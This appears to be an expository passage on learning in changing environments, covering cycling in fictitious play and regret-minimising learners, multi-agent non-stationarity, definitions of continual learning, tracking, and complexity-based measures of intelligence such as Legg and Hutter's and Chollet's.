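In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that even the frequencies can fail to settle. *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games* (2009) describes his example as a game in which one player tries to copy the other, who tries to stay one move ahead. In the simple version given in *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024), success pays 1 and failure pays 0. The only equilibrium is again for both players to choose each move one third of the time. But the game isn't zero-sum, because both players fail in three of the nine combinations.

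Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, ran a game from the same family that resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that a win scores 2, a loss 1 and a draw 0. After 100,000 rounds, the first player had used its three moves 31, 60 and 9 per cent of the time. After a million rounds, it had used them 39, 6 and 55 per cent of the time. In this game the stretches of a single move grow exponentially, so the latest ones always make up a large part of the record and keep shifting the frequencies. The failure depends on where play begins, though. About a third of 100,000 random starting policies led to frequencies almost exactly at equilibrium.

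Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) recount in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that Shapley's result overturned a common belief that learning explains why players would reach equilibrium. Play in his game spirals away from the equilibrium towards a cycle of six outcomes, and the same cycle appears under other learning rules. The cycle avoids draws, so in Ganzfried's version the players' combined payoff averages 1.5 per round, compared with 1 at the equilibrium.

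*Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) covers a general rock-paper-scissors in which wins and losses may differ in size. A continuous version of the best-reply process converges either to equilibrium or to a triangular cycle, depending on the payoffs. Fictitious play can be chaotic in other games with three moves per player, according to the history in *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007).

### Better learners go round in circles too

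Fictitious play is a crude method because it gives the first round as much weight as the latest and never randomizes its moves. But even learners with good regret guarantees cycle in zero-sum games.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of such learners. Each adds up what every move would have earned so far, then picks the mix of moves with the highest total after subtracting a penalty for extreme mixes. With one common penalty, the probability of a move is proportional to the exponential of its total. This is the multiplicative-weights rule, which Exp3 adapts to bandits. The paper models play in continuous time, where the average regret of these learners shrinks in proportion to 1/t, whatever the opponent does.

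Their theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their moves. If both learn by a rule from this family, then from almost every starting point their policies return infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where they began, so they cannot settle anywhere else. This can happen even when both players have low regret, because low regret limits only how much worse a player does than it would have done with its best fixed policy.

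The idea of the proof is easiest to follow for multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors. Each player's policy depends only on the leads of paper and of scissors over rock in that player's running totals, so four numbers determine both policies.

1. The speed at which a player's leads change depends on the opponent's mix and not on the leads themselves. A cloud of nearby starting points may therefore stretch and bend as play goes on, but its volume stays the same, as with a drop of dye in water that cannot be compressed.
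2. The product of all six move probabilities never changes. The logarithms of one player's three probabilities add up to a number that falls at three times the rate at which the player is winning, and one player's winnings are the other's losses. Since the product is constant, no probability can shrink to zero, and the four leads stay within bounds.
3. A cloud of constant volume is now moving about in a limited space. Snapshots taken at regular intervals cannot all avoid one another, because the room would run out. If two of them overlap, tracing both back in time shows that a later snapshot overlaps the original cloud. Henri Poincaré proved this in 1890 while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity.

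The second step alone rules out convergence to equilibrium. If A starts by playing the three moves with probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and B starts by playing each move equally often, the product of all six probabilities is 1/864 and stays there, whereas at equilibrium it is 1/729.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) compares learning in this game to the motion of a weight on a frictionless spring. If both players adjust their probability of heads by following the gradient of their payoff, the pair of probabilities keeps moving but stays at the same distance from equilibrium.

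Continuous-time analysis makes these learners look more stable than they are when they update in discrete steps. Let x and y be the deviations of the two players' probabilities from one half, and suppose that at each step x grows by 0.1y while y shrinks by 0.1x. Their distance from equilibrium then grows by about 0.5 per cent per step, and the players spiral outwards until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

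The theorem doesn't apply if no equilibrium uses all the moves. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the learners then abandon the moves that no equilibrium uses and circle among the rest. The learners are sure to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player sticks to one move.

### Opponents in games with states

Most games have more than one state, and there an opponent affects the dynamics as well as the reward. Let π(b | s) be the probability that the opponent plays b in state s. Averaging over its moves, as before, gives the process that the player faces:

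R(s, a) = Σ π(b | s) R(s, a, b),

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

For any fixed opponent policy π, the game is a Markov decision process with its own Bellman equation and best policy. If π changes, the reward and transition functions can change too. The best policy is therefore always a best reply to a particular opponent. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues derive this for any number of players.

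Suppose a second agent enters the grid of jelly beans. One bean lies one step from both agents, and if both step onto it, a coin toss decides who gets it. Another bean, which only the first agent can reach, lies two steps away and is worth 0.9 with γ = 0.9. If the second agent goes for the contested bean one time in ten, that bean is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 to the first agent, which should choose it. Once the second agent has learned to go for it every time, the contested bean is worth only 0.5, and the first agent should choose the other one, even though the map, the beans and the rule for ties haven't changed. The same happens in Go, where the next position a player sees includes the opponent's reply, so the player's transition function changes when the opponent's style does.

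Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the usual convergence proofs for methods such as Q-learning don't apply here. Papoudakis and colleagues describe a correction for stale replay buffers that reweights old transitions to fit current conditions. It significantly improved results on a StarCraft task. Another remedy is to show each agent what all the others observe and do, which a designer can do only during training. This helps because the reward for a given combination of moves stays the same even when the reward for one agent's move changes.

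### What does settle

Learning can still work in zero-sum games, where the players' average policies converge. If each player's average regret is at most ε, the best reply to B's average policy earns at most ε more per round than A earned, and the best reply to A's average policy earns at most ε more than B earned. A's and B's earnings add up to zero, so the two best replies together earn at most 2ε. In rock-paper-scissors a best reply never earns less than zero, so neither average policy can lose more than 2ε per round to any opponent.

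That result is useful to a designer who wants one strong policy to freeze and deploy. But the environment is still non-stationary for the players while they learn, because nobody plays the average. In rounds 17 to 22 of the fictitious play above, B plays paper every time, so scissors would win all six rounds.

Some learning rules make play itself settle. One of them, optimistic learning, steps in the direction of twice the latest gradient minus the one before, which amounts to guessing that the opponent will continue its current drift. In the matching-pennies example with steps of 0.1, the players' distance from equilibrium then shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per step instead of growing by 0.5 per cent. As both players spiral in to equilibrium, the reward for each move approaches a constant, so their environment eventually becomes stationary. The calculation assumes that both players use the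 rule, but a player can't choose its opponent's learning method.

Many practitioners ignore the problem and use independent learners, which treat the other agents as part of the environment and run an ordinary single-agent algorithm. Zhang and colleagues report that such learners may fail to converge in theory but can perform satisfactorily in practice. This may be partly because the environment changes slowly. Kim and colleagues model agents that keep their policies fixed while they collect a batch of experience and then all update at once. Each agent has a stationary problem to work on between updates, and larger batches make the updates less frequent. If each update is also small, earlier estimates remain nearly right, so an environment that is formally non-stationary can still be easy to learn in.

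### The price of playing safe

A player can also avoid having to track its opponent by playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. It then wins, draws and loses one third of the time each, whatever the opponent does. Its expected reward is zero against a beginner, a learner or an adversary that knows the policy in advance. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call the payoff a player can guarantee in this way its security level. An agent could stop learning once it has this policy, and against perfect players no other policy would do better.

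Mixing equally forgoes large winnings against weak players. A player could win 1 per round against an opponent that always plays rock, but the equal mix averages zero. Against the opponent that plays rock half the time, it forgoes 0.25 per round, or 250 over 1,000 rounds. The player can look for such a weakness without losing anything on average, since it sees the opponent's moves while mixing equally. After about 44 rounds, the estimated advantage of paper would typically be two standard errors above zero.

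A player that exploits what it has found can be exploited too. If it plays paper with probability λ and otherwise picks among the three moves with equal probability, it gains an average of 0.25λ per round against this opponent. But if the opponent switches to scissors, it could lose an average of λ per round, four times as much. A player that wants to average more than zero has to judge how quickly the opponent might change, which is the tracking problem again.

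Outside zero-sum games, a safe strategy can earn less than an adaptive one, even against competent opponents. In Ganzfried's version of Shapley's game, playing each move with equal probability guarantees an expected payoff of exactly 1 per round, while two players using fictitious play average 1.5 as their strategies cycle.

### When the payoffs change as well

Rewards can also change because of both a learning opponent and a schedule, as when two firms compete for customers in a market whose size varies with the season. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) analyses zero-sum games whose payoffs repeat after a fixed period while the equilibrium stays the same. It proves that the players' policies still repeatedly return close to their starting point. This result depends on both the repeating payoffs and the fixed equilibrium. If the payoffs instead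 shrink in proportion to 1/t², the players slow to a stop away from the equilibrium. In a simulation that alternated between two games with different equilibria, play did not return to its start.

The averages are less robust. Fiez and colleagues multiplied the payoffs of matching pennies by a sine wave, so for half of each period the player who normally wins when the coins match wins when they differ. The equilibrium is still to show heads half the time. The players follow their usual orbit in the first half of the period, and the reversed payoffs send them back along it in the second. They never complete a circle, so their average policy is the average over an arc, which generally differs from the equilibrium.

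The arc is short when the period is short, because in this construction no probability can change faster than 2 per unit of time. If a player starts by showing heads 80 per cent of the time and the period is 0.4 units, its average stays at 60 per cent or more, however long the game lasts. The average payoffs still converge to zero, the game's value, so a designer who looked only at the scores would see nothing wrong. But the average policy would favour heads, and an opponent that noticed could profit whenever the payoffs were not zero.

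## Is a changing environment only one with something hidden?

A program that learns by fictitious play may change its moves during a game, but it always follows the same rule, which is to play the best reply to the counts of its opponent's past moves. A player that knows this rule, including how it breaks ties, and also knows the program's opening move can keep the same counts, predict every move and win every round. For that player, the program is a complicated part of a fixed environment. This suggests an objection to much of the discussion so far, which is that perhaps environments never really change and agents merely fail to observe part of the state.

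Khetarpal and colleagues make the point for any decision process whose rewards or transitions vary with time. Adding the time t to the state, so that s becomes (s, t), makes the reward r(s, a, t) and the transition probabilities depend only on the state and the action. The process is then stationary but partially observable, because the agent sees s and not t. One can treat a hidden mode (such as which of ten versions of a grid is active) or an opponent's memory in the same way.

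They add that, conversely, any partially observable process can be treated as a time-varying one, since the observation and the time together identify the state. This holds within a single run, but if a hidden coin toss sets the rules before each run, two runs can have the same observation at the same time and still differ in what happens next.

### Two reward schedules

Suppose beans and onions swap rewards every 100,000 steps forever. The grid becomes stationary if the state includes a clock that counts from 0 to 199,999 and then restarts. The clock reading determines both the current rewards and the next reading, so the Bellman equation has one fixed solution over pairs of grid state and clock reading. The agent returns to each reading every 200,000 steps.

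It returns slowly, however. A ten-by-ten grid has 400 combinations of position and heading, not counting the items. Including the clock raises this to 80 million, so in ten million steps the agent would miss most of them. A cruder clock that shows only which half of the cycle it is gives 800 combinations, each visited 12,500 times on average. The agent then can't tell when a swap is near, but with γ = 0.9 this matters only for the last few dozen steps before the swap.

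The agent doesn't even need a clock. If it remembers the reward from its last bean or onion, it knows which half of the cycle it is in. It then gets about one item wrong after each swap, and its policy never changes. This is a simple case of in-context adaptation, in which an agent's behaviour changes while its parameters stay fixed. A Q-learner without such a memory has to overwrite its values after every swap and relearn the old ones after the next.

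Suppose the rewards follow a list of numbers with no pattern. Adding the time step t to the state still makes the process stationary, and a best policy still exists. But without resets, each time-stamped state comes up at most once, so the agent can't try two actions in the same state. Khetarpal and colleagues conclude that arbitrary change leaves no consistent signal and makes learning impossible.

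An agent can learn from old data even if situations never repeat exactly. If the reward for a bean rises by 0.001 every thousand steps, it never returns to an old value, yet an agent that fits a straight line to past rewards can predict the next one. The agent needs some regularity that makes old data relevant to new situations, and whether it finds one depends on how it describes the situation. In fictitious play, the three counts add up to the number of rounds played, so no set of counts ever recurs. But apart from ties, the best reply depends only on the differences between the counts, which return to zero every third round when the player wins every round.

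Stationarity therefore depends on how an environment is described, and a richer description can always restore it, as the objection says. But that doesn't necessarily leave the agent with less to learn. In the bandit problem used to prove the lower bound on dynamic regret, a new good arm is chosen at random at the start of each epoch. This problem also becomes stationary if the state includes the good arm and a clock. Yet even a learner that knew the full probability law governing the changes would have to find the good arm again in every epoch, with the same unavoidable loss.

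Looking for a hidden variable can still help. Theorists who keep the time-varying description usually assume either that rewards and transitions change no faster than a certain rate or that they stay constant for stretches. Khetarpal and colleagues observe that these assumptions give only a local view. A learner that assumes constant stretches fails to predict each swap of beans and onions, but one that looks for a cycle could predict the third swap from the first two.

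### What changes, and what drives the change

For most of their survey, Khetarpal and colleagues keep the time-varying description and classify changes by scope and driver. The scope is which components change: the rewards, the transitions, the available actions, the possible states, the possible observations, or the function that determines what the agent observes in each state. The driver is passive if the change doesn't depend on the agent's actions, active if it does, and hybrid if both kinds occur. They also call a driver "stationary" when tasks vary but the expected rewards and transitions stay the same, as when tasks come from a fixed mixture.

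| Change | Scope | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Bean, onion and walking tasks come up with fixed probabilities | rewards | stationary |
| Beans and onions swap rewards on a schedule | rewards | passive |
| Part of the grid freezes over in winter | transitions | passive |
| Dirt builds up on a robot's camera | observations | passive |
| A rock-paper-scissors opponent learns from the player's moves | rewards | active |

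An agent can influence active change but can at best forecast passive change. Active change is also the hardest kind to classify as a change of rules or a change of state. Behdin and colleagues give the example of Lyft's matching system, where each assignment moves a driver and so alters which matches are possible later. But if the state includes every driver's position, that move is an ordinary transition in a stationary process. The label "active change" fits better when the agent's actions alter something it cannot observe, such as the tastes of a recommendation system's users.

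Research on supervised learning, in which a program learns to label examples, distinguishes two ways that the hidden process producing the data can change (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026, *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*). In a real drift, the right answer for a familiar input changes. In a virtual drift, new kinds of input appear while the old answers stay right. The swap of beans and onions is a real drift, so the agent has to give up its old answer to accept the new one. If the input also shows which half of the cycle the agent is in, the first swap becomes a virtual drift, because a bean in the second half is a different input from a bean in the first. The right answer for each stays the same, and the agent has no reason to forget either.

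### Agents that never stop searching

Abel and colleagues accept the objection from the start. They define an environment as a function that takes a history, meaning the whole sequence of actions and observations so far, together with the next action, and gives the probability of each next observation. The length of the history reveals the time, so any reward schedule fits inside this one fixed function. Since no environment of this kind can count as changing, they define continual learning by what agents do:

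1. An agent is a function from histories to probabilities of actions.
2. The designer picks a basis, a set of simpler agents. This might be all the policies that a particular neural network can represent, one for each setting of its parameters.
3. A learning rule, such as gradient descent, selects a member of the basis after each history. An agent searches the basis if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour.
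4. The search ends if, after some possible history, the agent behaves like one and the same member for ever. An agent whose search never ends is a continual learner relative to that basis.
5. A problem is continual if all the best agents, among those the designer allows, are continual learners.

Behdin and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 32 units and 64 parameters. The network settles on one setting and the search ends if the step size of gradient descent eventually falls to zero, but the network never settles if the agent uses IDBD, an algorithm that adjusts the step size from experience.

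The grid with ten versions is continual relative to a basis of policies that look only at the current cell and usually pick the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes act at random. The same grid is no longer continual if the basis also includes agents that read the whole history. The best of these works out from recent rewards and collisions which version is active, and acts accordingly. Although it responds to every switch, it is a single fixed member of the basis, so it has no search left to do. The same grid also stops being continual if the designer allows only the original fixed policies, because the best allowed agent is then some compromise among the ten versions and doesn't search either.

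Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a degenerate case, every continual problem is no longer continual relative to some other basis. They also prove that any agent can be described as searching through infinitely many different bases that don't contain it. They deny that this makes the definition empty. They conjecture that any definition involving learning and convergence will need some arbitrary point of reference, and say that in practice the available memory and computing power narrow the choice. This is a fair reply for a designer who has a particular network in mind, but calling an environment continual is still incomplete without specifying for which agents. Analysis can't always determine whether it is continual for those agents, because no general procedure can decide whether a given agent's search ever ends.

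### When the world is bigger than the agent

If agents could be as large as necessary, a designer could always put the best one into the basis and end the search. Much therefore depends on how limited real agents are. Behdin and colleagues stress that an agent can never return to an earlier history, because each new step makes the history longer. Treating the whole history as the state makes any environment stationary, but then no agent visits the same state twice, as with the time-stamped states of the patternless schedule. An agent can learn only by treating different histories as alike, which it does by compressing them into an internal state of limited size.

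According to Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis, this compression usually leaves out something that matters. In a talk summarised by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023), Javed argued that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and that the agent couldn't represent the best policy even with infinite data. Whatever the agent leaves out will appear to it as unexplained change. It may then do best to use its few parameters for its present circumstances and reuse them when those circumstances pass. Javed concluded that algorithms that learn continually and need little computation are a promising approach.

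This hypothesis covers many problems and is false for some of them. A player needs very little memory to beat fictitious play, and a program has solved draughts. The hypothesis is more plausible when the world contains other agents. An agent with a million parameters can't store the parameters of an opponent its own size and still have room for anything else.

In experiments, researchers often create a big world artificially by restricting the agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) objects that such restrictions can be ad hoc and may limit the benefit of making the agent larger. It instead treats the agent as a computation running inside the environment. Such an agent is always constrained, whatever its size, and is equivalent to one facing a partially observable process with infinitely many states. However, the constraint may have little effect on reward in a particular problem.

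### Tracking in a world that stands still

A limited agent may need to keep learning even if its environment doesn't change. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) report in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that tracking, or continually adjusting to present conditions, can beat any algorithm that converges, even on a stationary problem. Koop (2008) describes the experiments in full in *Investigating Experience*.

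The simpler one uses a ring of twenty cells, ten black ones followed by ten white ones. At each step the agent either moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays and looks at the colour. It has to predict the probability y of seeing black, and its only adjustable parameter is a number w, with y = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). After each look it updates

w ← w + α(c − y),

where c is 1 for black and 0 for white. With α = 4 and w = 0, one look at black raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.88 and a second raises it to 0.92. A look at white then drops it to 0.23.

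The loss for each look is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the colour it saw. Half the cells are black, so the best fixed prediction is 0.5, with an average loss of 0.69. With a well-chosen step size, tracking reduced this to 0.10 when the agent looked on 80 per cent of steps, to 0.24 at 50 per cent and to 0.45 at 20 per cent. When looks were rare, letting w shrink towards zero between them also helped, because an old sighting is less informative about the present. Tracking works here because the agent doesn't know which cell it is in, and neighbouring cells usually have the same colour.

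A fixed rule with a one-bit memory would do at least as well as tracking. Suppose the agent remembers the last colour it saw and always gives that colour the same probability. For the three rates of looking, the best probabilities are about 98, 94 and 87 per cent, and the average losses are about 0.10, 0.22 and 0.39. Tracking beat every algorithm that settles on one value of w, but in the experiment w was in effect serving as the agent's memory. The result, like Abel and colleagues' definition, therefore depends on which agents are allowed.

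The second experiment used Go on a five-by-five board. Both players judged positions by adding up learned weights for small patterns of stones. The converging player learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself and then froze them. The tracking player started each game with random weights and, before every move, learned from 10,000 simulated games that began at the current position. It won 62.5 per cent of 200 games when the patterns covered single points, and 86.5 per cent when they covered up to three by three points, with less than half the computing time. A stone in the centre is usually valuable, but in one position that Koop shows, playing there loses and a normally poor corner move wins. The frozen weights favoured the centre, while the tracking player found the corner move.

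The score is weaker evidence for tracking than it appears, because some of the tracking player's advantage may come from planning at the moment of decision. That player could simulate the game from its current position, whereas the converging player chose its moves without looking ahead. Planning this way requires a simulator or a good model of the environment.

Even an agent that observes the full state of a stationary environment has to track changing values. *Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2009) points out that when an agent estimates the values of its policy and then improves the policy, those values change. To handle this, the paper uses a Kalman filter, a method for following a drifting quantity through noisy measurements. The filter treats the agent's own parameters as a hidden state to be estimated, which makes remembering and learning even harder to tell apart.

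### Remembering or relearning

Whether an agent should build a better internal state or continue learning depends largely on whether old conditions return. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a taxi agent that meets different traffic in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening. If it adjusts only to the present traffic, it spoils what it learned about the other periods and has to relearn them every day. If its state includes the time of day, it can keep a good policy for each period. But knowing the time of day won't help when a new bridge opens, because the agent has no experience of how the bridge affects traffic and has to learn it.

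Using an internal state also requires knowing what is worth remembering. Either the designer knows this in advance, or the agent has to learn it by experiencing enough changes. Continued learning does not require this knowledge, but the agent has to adapt again after every change, including changes it has experienced before.

In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) tested how much knowledge an agent should keep when conditions change gradually. Simulated robots learned to walk or run while their body mass varied, and another agent moved through four slippery rooms while the chance of a slip varied. The agents didn't observe the mass or the chance of a slip, which could return to earlier values. Methods that protected existing knowledge did better than methods that restored the ability to learn by resetting parts of the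 network. The best method kept several copies of the learned parameters, from fast-changing to slow-changing, with each copy drawing its neighbours' values towards its own. All these agents continued to learn, so the result is evidence against discarding knowledge quickly, not against continuing to learn. Resets might work better when changes are abrupt and never reverse.

An agent can also combine lasting knowledge with temporary adjustments. Koop reports that Silver tried this in nine-by-nine Go against the program GnuGo at its weakest setting. A player with only long-term weights, learned in advance, won 5 per cent of its games. One with only short-term weights, learned during each game, won 18 per cent, and one that used both won 32 per cent.

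## Why should changing and combined tasks demand more general learning?

A small memory can be enough to cope with a change, and so can relearning from scratch. Neither makes an agent a general learner. Platanios and colleagues nevertheless expect general learners to do best in a testbed with changing rewards and combined tasks, because they expect such a world to be more complex. Their argument has three premises:

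1. Highly specialised learners can do well in environments of low complexity.
2. Only agents with more general learning abilities can do well in environments of high complexity.
3. Rewards that change, and tasks that vary and combine, make an environment more complex.

The researchers don't defend the first two statements. They assume that some measure of complexity makes both true and propose a particular measure, but they don't show that this measure does.

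### The length of the best program

The measure builds on Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a string x. As Legg and Hutter explain in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints them all. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string produces it. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No algorithm can compute K for every string, so in practice we can only approximate it.

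Platanios and colleagues apply this idea to behaviour. If π* is the program that earns the most expected reward in an environment E, they define the complexity of E as K(π*), the length of the shortest program that behaves this way. They also prove that

K(E) ≥ K(π*) − c,

where K(E) is the complexity of the environment's own description and c is a constant. The proof constructs a planner. The planner contains a simulator of E, uses it to list everything that could happen up to some distant time, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. If it looks far enough ahead, its choices are optimal. Apart from the simulator, the planner is the same for every environment, so its length is K(E) + c. The shortest optimal program can't be longer than that.

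A simple world therefore never requires a complicated agent, and a complicated world may not require one either. Legg and Hutter describe a world with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, in which the reward is at its maximum whatever the agent does. K(E) is high, yet a program that does nothing is optimal. Similarly, adding new items, colours and scents to a grid increases K(E) but doesn't necessarily increase K(π*).

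By this measure, even Go is a simple game. Its rules fit in a short program, so a planner for playing it against a perfect opponent is short too. No computer could finish the planner's search, but K does not depend on running time. Jelly Bean World is also simple in this sense, because a finite simulator and a settings file generate its endless map. However long an agent lives there, the best program for it exceeds the combined length of the simulator and settings file by at most a constant.

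### Complexity without generality

Suppose beans and onions swap rewards every 100,000 steps, and a designer already has a good program for each set of rewards. Except just before a swap, the best policy is to run the program that fits the current rewards. Switching between the programs takes one extra instruction and the number 100,000, which is 17 bits long in binary. The schedule therefore adds little to K(π*), although it can badly hurt a learner that has to overwrite one policy to learn the other.

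Random change adds even less need for general learning. If a fair coin flip at every step determines whether beans bring +1 or −1, a bean is worth zero on average regardless of what happened before, so the best agent ignores beans. This agent can be simpler than the best agent for fixed rewards.

A fixed list of coin tosses does raise K(π*). Suppose the designer tosses a coin 1,000 times and uses the results to set the rewards for 1,000 stretches of 100,000 steps each. The optimal program must contain the list, so it is about 1,000 bits longer. But an agent that only remembers its last reward gets about one item wrong at each swap. With about 500 swaps, it loses about 1,000 units of reward in 100 million steps. The extra 1,000 bits add so little reward because K(π*) measures the complexity of the exact optimum, even when a far shorter program does nearly as well. Legg and Hutter are closer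 to the ordinary idea of difficulty when they call a problem difficult if its simplest *good* solution is complex.

A random table can also matter a great deal without requiring general learning. For example, an agent might repeatedly pass 1,000 doors, each of which opens only when pushed on the correct side, left or right, as set by a random table. K(π*) is again about 1,000 bits. The agent can learn to open them all by trying each door once and storing the result, and nothing it learns at one door helps at another.

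If a new table is drawn for every agent, the designer can no longer build the table in, so the agent has to learn. Yet K(π*) falls from about 1,000 bits to the length of a short rule, because the best program only has to push left, remember whether the door opened, and use the correct side from then on.

This happens because an optimal program can contain every fixed fact about its environment, so K(π*) measures how much the best agent has to contain. How much an agent has to learn depends instead on what it lacks at the start. Platanios and colleagues write that they deliberately blur the distinction between a policy and the algorithm that learns it, but their argument depends on that distinction. If complexity is measured by K(π*), complex environments do not always require general learning, because some require only a large memory. A better argument would start from the agent's uncertainty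 about which environment it is in.

### Many worlds instead of one

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version, universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in μ. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They want to give higher scores to agents that, on average, apply it correctly.

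Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple learner that records which action has led to the best rewards after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. This learner fails in an environment that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from the previous one. An agent that also keeps track of its last two actions succeeds there, so it scores higher still.

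This measure covers changing rewards without special provision. A world where beans and onions swap on a regular cycle is one more computable environment, and it gets fairly heavy weight because the cycle is easy to describe. The schedule based on 1,000 coin tosses gets almost no weight, because its description is about 1,000 bits longer. Universal intelligence therefore gives higher scores to agents that can deal with patterned change, because it requires them to handle many possible worlds, whether simple or complex.

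The universal intelligence measure is hard to turn into a test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, it can only be computed in the limit. The weight it gives each environment also depends on the choice of programming language. A constant of 20 bits is negligible in most theorems about Kolmogorov complexity, but here it can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

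Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, object that the weighting favours very simple tasks, and that a very simple program can beat the smartest human at many of them. They add that other agents almost never appear under this weighting, and they compare using it to evaluating agents for life on Mars.

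### Tests with other agents in them

An early prototype of a universal test supports this complaint. Agents moved between connected cells, collecting rewards left by a character called Good and avoiding penalties left by another called Evil. Both characters repeated a fixed sequence of moves. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, report that humans usually scored similarly to relatively simple agents. They suggest that the test may have given too little weight to social intelligence, the ability to perform well among other agents. It may also have neglected the gradual build-up of knowledge, so the result doesn't show that the problem was a lack of social tasks.

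Adding other agents to a test does not make it more social if those agents are unresponsive. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) shows that a definition of social intelligence depends mostly on the abilities of the other agents. This makes the test circular, because its difficulty depends on the other agents' intelligence, and intelligence is what the test is supposed to measure.

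Hernández-Orallo and colleagues try to break the circle by building up the population in stages, in what they call the Darwin-Wallace distribution. They start with randomly generated agents, most of them very simple, and let them interact. An agent whose average reward so far is R, between −1 and 1, is removed at each step with probability

d = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε,

and a new agent takes its place. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the worst possible agent has an 11 per cent chance of removal and the best a 1 per cent chance. After many steps, the survivors are better at dealing with one another, and an agent tested among them faces a harder problem.

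At each step in this design, there is a small probability that a newly drawn environment will replace the current one, while the agents stay. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues include this change to favour adaptable agents over ones that specialise in a particular environment. If the probability is 0.001, an environment lasts 1,000 steps on average, which leaves time to learn something about it. The researchers concede that the full procedure is impractical and suggest using agents that have passed one level of the test to populate the next.

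Opponents that learn can make a test harder without the designer inventing new tasks, but they don't necessarily make it broader. A program can improve for years against ever stronger Go players and still learn only Go.

### The cost of a new skill

Both universal intelligence and the social tests score an agent by the reward it collects, but a designer can often increase that reward without making the agent better at generalising. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the example of a program that stores situations in a table with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited training data, this program could play any video game well, even though it can barely generalise.

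Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out the averaging, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Value is how much the tester cares about the task. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Both are measured as fractions of the length of the shortest adequate solution. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.5, and both have priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.4 and the other 0.9, dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first and 0.5/1 = 0.5 for the second, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

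Generalisation difficulty compares the shortest program that performs optimally in training with the shortest program that performs well enough in the test. It is the fraction of the test program that one would still have to write, given the training program. If the test program is 1,000 bits long and the training program supplies all but 200 of them, the difficulty is 0.2. When beans and onions swap on a regular cycle and training covers several full cycles, the difficulty is close to zero, because the training program already handles every later swap.

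Chollet's measure also gives an agent almost no credit for learning the 1,000 doors. If the agent practises on all of them, it has no new doors to generalise to. If it practises on 500 and is tested on the rest, the difficulty is close to 1, because the table for the practised doors contains no information about the others. But then an agent can do well only by luck, and Chollet counts only training that leads to sufficient skill. This low credit is correct, even though the world is demanding by K(π*).

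A stricter version of generalisation difficulty also subtracts whatever the developer has built in, so a task counts only if neither the system nor its developer was prepared for it. This standard is hard to meet because developers usually know a published benchmark well. In Chollet's basic formula, each system starts every task with only its built-in knowledge. He notes that one could extend the formula to a lifetime of overlapping tasks, which is the case that matters for never-ending learning.

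Like universal intelligence, the formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so testers can only approximate it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark built on this definition of intelligence, a set of abstract visual puzzles, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

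### Which changes test generality?

A change tests general learning if earlier experience helps the agent with it but still leaves the agent something new to learn. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, similarly call a system open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable for an observer. The products are novel if less predictable ones are always still to come, and learnable if a longer record of past products makes later ones more predictable. A television showing random noise is not novel in this sense, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about the noise. One that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels is not learnable. We can apply the same two conditions to a sequence of tasks, with the agent as the observer.

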